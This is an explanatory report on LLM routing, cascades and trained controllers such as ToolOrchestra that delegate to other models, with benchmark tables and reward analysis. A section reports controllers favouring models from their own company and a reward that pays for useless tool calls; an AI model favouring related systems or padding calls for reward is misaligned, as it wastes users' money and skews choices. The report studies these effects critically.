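
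## How well learned routers choose, in tests and in commercial use

Methods for estimating capability profiles range from looking up a few similar queries to training a large neural network, but in tests they lead to almost equally good choices. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The benchmarks already contain every model's results, so scoring a router's choices doesn't require running the models again. The researchers gave all the methods the same training and test queries, and tried most of the methods with six encoders.

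The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the encoders, and how many percentage points the best method fell short of the oracle.

| Benchmark | Models in pool | Nearest neighbours | Best method | Gap to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39 | 80.39 | 11.30 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.36 | 68.38 | 14.27 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.16 | 67.51 | 30.46 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.08 | 82.12 | 12.69 |
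| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.78 | 86.85 | 11.05 |

The top five methods on each benchmark differed by an average of only 0.22 points, and none of the pairs the researchers could compare showed a statistically significant difference. Accounting for cost didn't separate the leading methods either. Even the best combination of method and encoder was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

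More elaborate methods sometimes did worse. IRT-Router averaged 72.4% across the five benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for nearest neighbours, partly because its accuracy depended heavily on the encoder. On RouterBench, it scored 80.3% with most encoders but 63.6% with one.

On RouterBench, several routing methods scored exactly 80.27% with different encoders, which suggests that they sent every query to the same model. The best method averaged 80.39%, only 0.12 percentage points higher.

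### What the routers learn

Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are stronger overall, but not which ones will solve a particular hard query. They call a query hard if few models in the pool answer it correctly (at most three in the four smaller pools). Hard queries made up between 8.5% and 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle.

That figure alone doesn't show that the routers are at fault. If only two of nine models solve a query, the strongest model has often failed on it too. Any router that favours strong models will therefore do badly on queries selected this way.

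The routers' choices are better evidence. They picked each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, and they picked the strongest model far more often than the rest, although the correct answers to hard queries were spread much more evenly across the pool.

Different routers also had similar accuracy, though they made different mistakes. Some pairs of routers chose different models on as many as 70% of queries, but the median difference in accuracy between two routers was about half a percentage point or less. Each router in a pair solved some queries that the other missed, and these gains nearly cancelled out.

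The researchers also measured how well the routers ranked the models. They took every case where one model answered a query correctly and another didn't, and counted how often the router gave the model that was right the higher score. Guessing would get 50%. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours got 66.5% and eleven other routers got between 63.7% and 66.7%. So the routers have learned something about the models, but ranking strong models above weak ones on every query would also beat guessing.

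### More training data

To test whether the routers had seen too few examples, Lu and colleagues expanded the training set of Nine-by-30k from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, each with results from the same nine models. They also used a larger encoder and trained it together with the router instead of leaving it fixed.

More data alone raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 0.47 points, training the encoder raised it by 0.42, and using a larger encoder raised it by 0.13. All three changes together raised it by 1.24 points, from 68.14% to 69.38%, which was still 13.27 points below the oracle.

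Nearest neighbours also reached 69.38% with the larger dataset and encoder, without any training of the encoder. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of the expensive training by storing more past results. Even if every further thirteenfold increase in data added another 1.24 points, reaching the oracle's score would take more than ten such increases.

### A second comparison

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, found much the same pattern. It tested routers on a pool of twenty small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and a pool of thirteen leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

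| Average accuracy (%) | Small models | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The two pools were tested on different questions, so the columns aren't comparable. In both pools, the best router beat the best single model by a few points. It grouped similar queries into 64 clusters, much like Jitkrittum and colleagues' method.

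The best router also came close to the fourth row, where each dataset has one fixed model. Routers can therefore get most of their benefit from recognizing whether a query is a mathematics problem or a programming task. Even a weak encoder can tell mathematics from code, which explains why the best router's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when the researchers replaced a 7-billion-parameter encoder with one about 300 times smaller.

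The routers had more trouble with individual questions. On questions that at most three of the twenty small models got right, two of the leading routers chose a correct model less than 25% of the time. That is better than choosing at random, which would succeed at most 15% of the time.

### How much of the gap is real

The oracle's score includes successes that nobody could have predicted, so its lead over real routers overstates how much routing could improve.

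Random variation is one source of these. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that picks one of them will succeed half the time, however well it chooses. But if a benchmark records one answer from each model, the oracle will score 75%, because at least one of the two answers will be correct that often.

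Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, measured this effect with 30 answers to each question from each of eleven open models. For a question that the models answer correctly with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_M, the calculation compares two quantities:

R = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, p_M

U = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M)

R is the highest accuracy a router can reach if it must choose one model. U is the chance that at least one model answers correctly when all of them try independently. The difference between U and R, which no router can recover with a single call, averaged 0.4 points on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics, 3.5 on the harder problems of MATH-500 and 5.1 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

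This is a fairly small part of the gap on GSM8K, where Chen gives all the figures. The best single model averaged 96.3%, R averaged 99.0% and U averaged 99.4%, so a perfect one-call router could still close most of the gap. But R is somewhat too high, because it takes the highest of eleven estimates that each contain some luck.

Lu and colleagues made a similar check on Nine-by-30k. They collected ten new answers from each of the nine models to each of the 5,000 test queries, and counted a model as correct on a query if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The best router had originally scored 68.4%, so 93% of the gap between it and the oracle remained.

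So one-off luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, but the 93% is approximate. The researchers rescored only the oracle, although the routers' accuracy might also have changed. A majority vote also counts a model that is right 60% of the time as always right, although a router that chose it would fail 40% of the time.

Repeated sampling also can't remove luck that is the same in every sample. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question may still prefer the same option every time. If eight models each do this, and their preferences are unrelated, at least one of them will be right on 90% of such questions. Sampling each model ten times would make these lucky answers look like real skill. A router could learn nothing useful from them unless the same preferences also happened to work on similar questions.

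With very strong models, the gap can nearly disappear. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) repeated the measurement on MATH-500 with three models. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron reasoning models each answered 96.1% correctly, and Llama-3.3-70B answered 76.2%. Choosing the best model for each problem would have added only 1.27 points to the better Nemotron model's score, and calling all three would have added another 0.59. An oracle based on one recorded answer per model could have scored anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the benchmark happened to record. But two models already scored above 96%, which left little room for a gap, so harder questions might still show one.

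#### Task type

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, offers a different explanation. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. The questions covered seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. Lee ran the whole test twice with identical settings meant to remove randomness, but 5.37% of the results changed.

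Counting only answers that were correct both times, the best single model solved 245 questions and the oracle solved 274, a difference of 29. Using one fixed model for each type of task would recover 21 of those, and choosing separately for each language would recover two more. A more sophisticated router could therefore add at most six, too few to distinguish from the variation between runs.

However, Lee chose the best model for each task type on the same questions used to score that choice, which makes the gain look larger than it is. If all fourteen models had the same 80% success rate on every task type and made unrelated mistakes, the top scorer on the 42 questions of one type would solve about 4.4 more than average by luck alone. Picking the top scorer for each of the seven types would therefore add about 31 questions, while the top scorer on all 294 questions would solve only about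 12 more than average. Choosing by task type would seem to gain about 19 questions over using the best single model, even though all the models were equally good.

Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect in this test was probably smaller. But the results on the 21 questions likely overstate how much a fixed table of models would gain on new questions.

Task type also plays a smaller role in the larger studies. In *LLMRouterBench*, choosing the best model for each dataset closed only 5.1 of the 23.6 points between the best small model and the oracle. On Nine-by-30k, Lu and colleagues found that the best router still scored 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle within each of the four larger subject groups. Although task type seems to explain most of what routers already achieve, it does not seem to explain most of their remaining gap to the oracle.

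#### Scoring errors

A benchmark can also mark answers wrongly. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) had four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 answer 51,689 queries and used another copy of one of these models to grade the answers. For two multiple-choice tests, they also compared the chosen letter with the correct one.

The grader understated the largest model's lead over the smallest on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and overstated it on MedQA, a set of medical questions. It put the lead at 15.9 points on MMLU and 50.7 on MedQA, while matching the answer letters gave 28.9 and 40.4. The grader often accepted well-written medical answers that ended with the wrong letter.

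Limits on answer length caused further errors. They cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU and 57% on MedQA, sometimes before the model had stated its choice.

Garg and Sagtani conclude that estimates of the potential gain from routing are substantially inflated. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that these estimates are unreliable, because the grader underestimated the benefit of a larger model on MMLU. They also measured the gap between a small model and a large one, not the gap between a router and the oracle.

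Their findings apply only partly to Nine-by-30k, which scores most answers with fixed rules and rarely uses a language model. But fixed rules can also misjudge answers. About two thirds of its test queries are reading-comprehension and similar questions, where the score often depends on matching the expected words. A model that tends to write longer answers could lose points on every attempt, and ten samples wouldn't reveal the scoring error. Of the four groups, this one also had the largest gap to the oracle, at 15.6 points.

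#### What a query can reveal

Even when two models really differ and the scoring is correct, a query's text may not show which model will do better on it. Suppose one model solves half the queries in a set and another solves only the other half. An oracle that always picks the right model scores 100%. If nothing in the text shows which half a query belongs to, the best possible router scores 50%.

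Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) make the general point in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the most a router can gain from the query lies between zero and the oracle's lead over the best single model. That lead can be large even if the query contains no useful information, and a router can fail to use information that is there.

Researchers tested eight small models on four benchmarks. The oracle was 9.7 to 30.7 points ahead of the best single model, and the best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that lead. With only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, the researchers couldn't show statistically that the best of their eleven main policies beat the strongest single model, but they could show that all eleven fell short of the oracle.

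Most of the oracle gap is therefore probably not due to random variation between runs, at least on Nine-by-30k. Nobody has measured the best accuracy possible from the query alone, so it is unknown how much of the gap a better router could close. The failure of 21 different methods, and the small benefit from thirteen times as much data, suggest that this limit isn't far above what routers already achieve.

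### Cascades

Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more than the query, such as part of a model's attempt at answering it. A *cascade* already does something like this. It sends the query to a cheap model first, and a program scores the answer. If the score is below a threshold, the cascade sends the query to a stronger model.

A model's attempt at a query can provide information that the query alone doesn't. For example, you can't tell from a request for a sorting function whether a cheap model will make a mistake, but you often can by running its code on a few test cases. Some failures are visible even without a test. In Chen's experiment with reasoning models, 31 of the 45,000 answers ran to the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of these ended by repeating the same text. A program that detected the repetition could stop the model early and send the problem elsewhere.

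Suppose a cheap model is right 70% of the time and costs 1 cent, and a strong one is right 90% of the time and costs 10 cents. The strong model solves everything the cheap one solves, and two thirds of the rest. A checker rejects 80% of the cheap model's wrong answers, but also 10% of its right ones.

1. The cheap model answers 70% of the queries correctly. The checker accepts 63% and wrongly rejects 7%, which the strong model then also gets right.
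2. The cheap model answers the other 30% wrongly. The checker rejects 24%, and the strong model solves two thirds of these, or 16%.
3. The total is 63 + 7 + 16 = 86% correct.
4. The cascade calls the strong model on 31% of queries, so the average cost is 1 + 0.31 × 10 = 4.1 cents.

If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the cascade yields 38.9 cents after costs, compared with 35 for always using the strong model and 34 for always using the cheap one. Splitting queries randomly between the two models at the same average cost of 4.1 cents would get only about 77% right.

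Most of this advantage depends on the checker. If it rejected 31% of answers at random, the cascade would get 76% right, slightly less than the random choice, because each escalated query would incur the cost of both models.

A cascade can also exceed R, the limit for a router that makes a single call. If two models each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem and the checker is perfect, trying one and then the other succeeds 75% of the time. Retrying the same model can work as well as switching to another. In Chen's experiment, three answers from the smaller Nemotron model were about as likely to include a correct one as answers from three different models.

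In practice, checking can be the hard part. Li and colleagues tested a cascade called FrugalGPT and two routers that choose before seeing an answer, HybridLLM and RouteLLM. All three chose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, a much cheaper open model. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing randomly between the two models at the same total cost, calculated here from their published scores.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cost of the test ($) | Random choice at the same cost (%) |
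|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7 | 6.93 | – |
| HybridLLM | 57.6 | 18.65 | 56.7 |
| FrugalGPT (cascade) | 59.7 | 59.15 | 60.2 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | 111.26 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0 | 125.60 | – |

The cascade did slightly worse than the random choice. It spent most of its money on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scored 23.9%, compared with 26.6% for GPT-5 alone. On the science questions of GPQA, it rarely escalated and scored 59.7%, although GPT-5 would have scored 84.3%. Its checker, a neural network trained to score answers, apparently detected the exam's difficulty but not most of Qwen's mistakes in science.

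RouteLLM was more accurate than GPT-5 alone and cost 11% less. All of its accuracy gain came from two of the ten datasets, and Qwen did better than GPT-5 on both.

These results come from one cascade that used a single learned checker with one default setting, so they aren't enough to rule out cascades in general. Cascades work best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with code that has tests. They are a poor choice when the user needs a quick reply, because a difficult query has to go through two models, one after the other.

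### Routers in commercial use

Companies have a strong reason to use routers, because a small saving on each query adds up over millions of users. Li and colleagues tested the commercial automatic router from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. The router scored 49.7% on nine of the ten datasets used for the leading models. GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, scored 65.6% on the same nine.

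The router saved little money to make up for its lower score. It cost $82 to run on these datasets, compared with $107 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another model in the router's pool, matched its score for $31, so a developer could have got the same accuracy for less than half the price by always calling that model.

The test is limited because OpenRouter sets its own pool of models, which differed from the other routers' pool, and because the result describes the product as it was in late 2025. The researchers also counted a request as wrong if it still failed after ten retries.

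#### The router in ChatGPT

The best-known router reached the public in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request, such as asking the model to think hard. OpenAI said it kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness.

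These signals are plentiful, but some are weak evidence that the router chose well. A user may be satisfied with a fluent wrong answer, just as the grader in Garg and Sagtani's experiment accepted wrong medical answers.

The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had been broken for part of the day, which made the model seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic routing, a fast mode and a thinking mode.

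Routing didn't necessarily save money either. Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had stopped routing automatically for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. They got the fast model by default but could still choose the reasoning model.

#### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, introduced its Auto Router in October 2026. In the company's own test, the router scored ten points below Claude Opus 5.5 and cost a third as much.

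Whether that is a good trade depends on what a correct answer is worth. Suppose the points are percentages of tasks completed correctly, and a task costs 3 cents with Opus and 1 cent with the router. The router then saves 2 cents per task but loses, on average, a tenth of the value of a correct answer. The router is the better choice only if a correct answer is worth less than 20 cents. For a programmer whose time costs a dollar a minute, even a small mistake would cost more than the router saves.

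The result also doesn't show by itself that the router chooses well, because any mixture of a cheap model and an expensive one saves money and loses some accuracy. If the cheap model cost a tenth as much as Opus and scored 15 points lower, sending 26% of tasks to Opus at random and the rest to the cheap model would also cost a third as much as using Opus alone, and would score about 11 points lower. The router would beat this random mixture by only one point. If the cheap model scored 30 points lower than Opus, the random mixture would lose 22 points, and the router would beat it by 12.

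## ToolOrchestra, a small model trained to direct larger ones

A router chooses a model once, usually from the query alone, but in a task with several steps, the best next tool often depends on what the last one returned. In November 2025, Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong published *ToolOrchestra*, a method for training a controller to choose tools one step at a time. They used it to train Orchestrator-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that can call much larger models, including GPT-5.

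Orchestrator-8B can take up to 50 turns per task. In each turn, it writes out some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning. It attempted each training task several times and a program scored the attempts, so nobody had to label the right tool for each step. Training then made the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

### Tools and practice tasks

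The training tools included web search, a search engine for local documents, a Python interpreter, and language models specialized in mathematics or code. They also included general models, from small open ones such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini up to GPT-5. Every tool had the same kind of listing, so the controller could call GPT-5 the same way it called a search engine.

Developers' descriptions of their own language models can mislead a controller, so the researchers based theirs on trial runs. They had each model attempt ten training tasks picked at random. Another language model then read the tasks, attempts and results, and wrote a paragraph on each model's strengths and weaknesses. According to the paragraph on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the model is advanced in mathematics and strong in biology, but can make mistakes in the exact names of chemicals.

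Ten tasks are very little evidence for such a detailed description. The paragraph covers seven fields (mathematics, biology, physics, engineering, chemistry, the humanities and coding), so each has fewer than two tasks on average. Chemistry could be listed as a weakness because of one unlucky attempt.

The researchers also gave each training task a random subset of the tools and changed the prices between tasks, following the price lists of ten companies that host models. Because of these changes, no single habit worked every time. The controller could have learned to call GPT-5 out of habit if that model had always been available at the same price.

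Some of the practice tasks came from an existing collection of reasoning questions. For the rest, a language model invented settings, such as a railway, and gave each one a database, tools for reading and changing it, and tasks with a correct sequence of tool calls. The researchers discarded tasks that language models couldn't solve in eight tries and tasks that needed no tool calls. An attempt succeeded if it left the database in the right state, worked on the right entries and gave the user the required information. The published set has 4,063 of these tasks, but according to NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts were enough for the training.

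### How the reward works

The reward combines correctness, cost, speed and the user's preferences among tools. A program measures every attempt at a task on each of these, then rescales each measure so that it runs from 0 to 1 within the group of attempts. The cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost, for example, and the most expensive gets 0. If all the attempts are equal on a measure, they all get 0 for it. A successful attempt then earns

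R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

where each m is a rescaled measure and each w is a weight between 0 and 1. A failed attempt earns R = 0. The training compares attempts by their *advantage*:

A = (R − the group's mean R) / (the standard deviation of R in the group)

Choices in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the weights are 1 for outcome, 0.5 for cost and 0 for everything else, and the controller makes three attempts.

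| Attempt | Outcome | Cost measure | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at 10 cents | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| Solved at 30 cents | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Failed at 20 cents | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training reinforces the cheap solution most, but it also reinforces the expensive one because succeeding at a high cost is better than failing. If the third attempt had also succeeded, the three would differ only in cost. Their rewards would then be 0.5, 0 and 0.25, and the advantage of the 30-cent attempt would drop from 0.27 to −1.22. Training therefore pushes the controller hardest to save money on tasks it can already solve.

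Under this design, three successful attempts that cost 10.00, 10.01 and 10.02 cents would get the same advantages as three that cost 10, 20 and 30, so a trivial saving can count as much as a large one. A failed attempt gets no reward whatever it cost, so training doesn't encourage the controller to give up early on a hopeless question.

User preferences affect the reward through weights on individual tools. In one example, a user has confidential data on a company server and wants to avoid outside services as far as possible. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for everything else. The measure for each tool is the number of calls, so the reward favours calling the preferred tools more often, even if the extra calls are useless. Because no weight can be negative, also sending the data to an outside model does not lower an attempt's reward.

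### Results

The researchers used three tests, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FRAMES and τ²-Bench. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, the controller talks with customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and uses tools to solve their problems.

The table shows scores in per cent and the average cost per question on HLE and FRAMES. "Basic tools" are search, a code interpreter and task-specific functions.

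| Controller and tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, basic tools and other models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
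| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

Orchestrator-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with basic tools on all three tests, for less than a third of the cost. Its lead on τ²-Bench is uncertain, because OpenAI had reported 84.2 for GPT-5 and the researchers couldn't reproduce that figure. GPT-5 without tools cost even less. On HLE and FRAMES together, Orchestrator-8B scored about 12 points higher than GPT-5 without tools for an extra 3 cents per question, which is worth paying if a correct answer is worth more than about 25 cents.

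Newer models have since far exceeded these HLE scores, but the results are still useful for comparing controllers that had the same tools.

Surprisingly, GPT-5's HLE score fell from 35.1 to 21.2 when it could also call other models, which was lower than its score with no tools. It mostly called GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so a weaker model did much of the work.

### What the training changed

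Orchestrator-8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, so the last two rows of the table show the effect of training. Access to other models had already raised Qwen3-8B's HLE score by 25.9 points, and training added another 6.5. Most of the system's ability on this exam therefore comes from the larger models. Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds.

The number of calls per problem, averaged over the three tests, shows where the savings came from.

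| Controller | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Other models | Search and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

In a preliminary trial on 300 HLE questions, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, without ToolOrchestra's training, to get the best results at the lowest cost, and it still turned to GPT-5 in 73% of cases. A model without this training may have learned that GPT-5 is strong, but not when a cheaper model would do just as well. The training teaches this by comparing attempts at the same task that used different tools.

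A prompt can also contain such experience if someone collects it first. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model study a controller's past runs, with their scores and costs, and repeatedly revise the controller's instructions. On GAIA's research-like tasks, this raised the success rate by 3 percentage points and cut the average cost by 18.5% without changing the model's parameters. Training a controller on examples of good delegation raised the success rate by 11.5 points. ToolOrchestra never revised the instructions of its prompted controllers, so its results show that learning from experience helps, but not that it requires reinforcement learning.

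Some of the improvement may also come from skills other than choosing tools. *Maestro* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised its controller's score from 52.7% to 70.1%, and attributes the whole gain to better routing. But the controller sometimes wrote malformed calls early in training, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format. Reinforcement learning also does not always help. In *AgentOrch* (2026), models planned whole workflows after training on 3,000 examples. Further reinforcement learning reduced the error rates of four models but did not make the plans of Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B more accurate.

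### Models that were not in the training

To test whether Orchestrator-8B had learned to use only one set of tools, the researchers replaced the language models it could call with others, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-3-27B. They wrote the new models' descriptions in the same way as before and kept the basic tools.

Orchestrator-8B still did better than every other controller with these tools. It scored 22.0 on HLE, compared with 17.8 for Claude Opus 4.1, the next best, and had the lowest cost. So it had learned something about delegation that carried over to unfamiliar models. But its HLE score fell from 37.1 to 22.0, its τ²-Bench score fell from 80.2 to 48.8, and its cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents. The new set had no GPT-5, and a controller this small depends heavily on the models it can call.

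GPT-5 did even worse as a controller here than in the main test, scoring 16.4 on HLE at 81.3 cents. With the basic tools alone, it had scored 35.1 at 30.2 cents. If it had never called another model, it would have done much better and beaten Orchestrator-8B on all three tests. This suggests that prompted controllers can misjudge whether to do the work themselves, which is the most basic decision in delegation.

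A second test kept the original models but used a price list not seen in training. Orchestrator-8B's scores barely changed, and its cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. This was the largest percentage drop of any controller, but it doesn't prove that Orchestrator-8B adapted to the new prices. A controller that already used the discounted models more often would save more without changing its choices.

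### Do controllers favour related models?

The researchers attribute the poor choices of prompted controllers to two biases. The controllers favor models related to themselves, as when GPT-5 calls GPT-5-mini, and they favor the strongest model regardless of cost. The evidence for the second bias is fairly direct, since Claude Opus 4.1 sent 86% of its calls to language models to GPT-5, and Qwen3-8B sent 71%.

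The evidence that models favor related models is weaker. In the preliminary trial, GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, but GPT-5-mini was also cheap and capable, and the instructions asked for low cost, so GPT-5 could have chosen it for its price. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B called another copy of itself 4.8 times per problem and GPT-5 only 1.8 times, but the copy was also cheaper. A cleaner test would offer equally good models at the same price from several companies, or hide their names.

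It is also unclear how far newer models share this bias. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from seven companies a tool for handing part of a task to any of the others. They compared the share of calls that went to a model from the same company with the share expected by chance. For example, if a company has three models in the pool, two of the ten models each can call are from the same company, so the share expected by chance is 20%.

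GPT-5.5 chose models from its own company 3.65 times as often as chance, though in only 52 calls. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose their own companies' models about 1.5 times as often as chance. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than chance. Favoring a related model isn't always a mistake, because it may be the best one for the job. The model pool dates from April 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

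Gao and colleagues also measured how often a controller chose the model with the best record on the skill the task required. Controllers given only a list of model names did so in 14.2% of scored calls, not much more than the 10% expected from guessing among ten models. The figure rose to 29.5% when controllers could look up a profile of each model's past results, but was 20.8% when the same profiles were already in the prompt.

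The best model's share of scored calls rose to 29.5% because the controllers made far fewer calls to other models. Scored calls fell from 339 to 122, with calls to the best model dropping from about 48 to 36 and calls to other models from about 291 to 86. Task success hardly changed, partly because the controllers seldom delegated. Even when given only the models' names, they averaged 0.41 calls per task on GAIA and almost none on the customer-service tasks.

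### Two successors

Controllers like these are already available to users. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two learned controllers that users can each call like a single model. Two research systems from 2026 show more clearly how the training has developed, and both hide the models' names from the controller.

In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter controller first on 61,201 successful examples from a stronger controller. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that the stronger controller had failed. The controller can answer directly or split a task into parts and give each part to one of nine commercial models. The reward for a correct answer is between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost, and the reward for a wrong one is at most 0.1, so a cheap wrong answer always scores lower than an expensive correct one.

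During reinforcement learning, the models appeared only as "Worker 1", "Worker 2" and so on, and the numbers changed with every task, so the controller had to judge each worker by what it returned. When the researchers left the real names visible, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in each field, but the average cost rose from 16 to 82 cents per query. The extra accuracy is therefore worth paying for only if a correct answer is worth more than 65 dollars. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone doesn't stop a controller from overusing expensive models, at least when cost has such a small weight in the reward.

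Across 13 tests, the controller averaged 48.1% before training, 61.3% after the first stage and 77.0% at the end of training, at a cost of 10 cents per query. The strongest rival system averaged about 66%. The main comparison has no figures for sending every query straight to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine workers, so it doesn't show whether the controller does better than that.

Cui and colleagues also ran ToolOrchestra on the same tests. It averaged about 44% at 81 cents per query, a lower score than their own controller got before any training. This casts some doubt on how well ToolOrchestra works outside its original tests. But Cui and colleagues were testing a rival's system, on tasks and models that differed from those in its training, and it might have scored much higher with a better configuration.

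*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in how ToolOrchestra assigns credit. ToolOrchestra gives every choice in an attempt the same credit, so if the attempt fails, even a good first call becomes less likely. E3-ORCH's controller sets one intermediate goal at a time, plans the steps towards it and assigns each step to a model. During training, the program returns to a decision, tries alternatives from the same point and compares what follows, so that each decision gets credit for its own consequences.

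Each decision is followed by n attempts, and its reward depends on how many succeed. The reward is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts, assuming a uniform prior for both. A perfect record therefore earns more when there are more attempts, with 0.83 for one success in one attempt and 0.996 for four in four. One flaw is that two successes in four attempts earn 0.92, more than one in one. But replacing the formula with the plain success rate lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points. The researchers also calculate separate advantages for performance, cost and valid plans before adding them. Combining the rewards first, as ToolOrchestra does, lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

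The resulting 7-billion-parameter controller beat the best rival on each of seven tests by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It doesn't see the models' names either, but it gets rankings of their ability and cost. During training, it learned to send the cheaper model a larger share of calls on mathematics problems (up from 59% to 75%) and a smaller share on simulated household tasks (down from 55% to 32%). The choice was simple because the two models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B that differed in how much text they could handle.

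The two successors' scores aren't comparable, mainly because the systems direct very different models. On GAIA, Uno-Orchestra scored 82.0% with leading commercial models, and E3-Orch scored 20.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and colleagues had the same trained E3-Orch controller call GPT-5-mini, its score rose to 45.7%. That 25-point gain is far larger than E3-Orch's lead over the best rival controller, which was about 3 points with either model.

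## Scientific agents and their specialist software, from the Virtual Lab to ToolUniverse

A language model that designs proteins depends on its tools much more than Orchestrator-8B, which could have attempted many of its tasks without help. The model can explain how an antibody binds to a virus, but it needs other programs to calculate the shape of either one, and it can't check their results by redoing the calculations.

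### The Virtual Lab

In July 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research institute, described a system of language-model agents called the Virtual Lab in *Nature*. It designed *nanobodies*, small antibody fragments, to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent acted as principal investigator and created others with roles such as immunologist and machine-learning expert. Another agent criticized their work.

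These agents were general models with assigned roles. Three specialist programs did the protein calculations, as a Stanford University lecture on the project outlines:

- ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, picked out mutations likely to leave the nanobody stable.
- AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the mutated nanobody and the virus's spike protein would fit together.
- Rosetta estimated the energy of the binding between them.

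In Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), project leader James Zou recalls that the agents asked for certain tools and the researchers added them. The agents also adapted the task to the tools, preferring nanobodies to ordinary antibodies partly because programs can model smaller molecules with more confidence.

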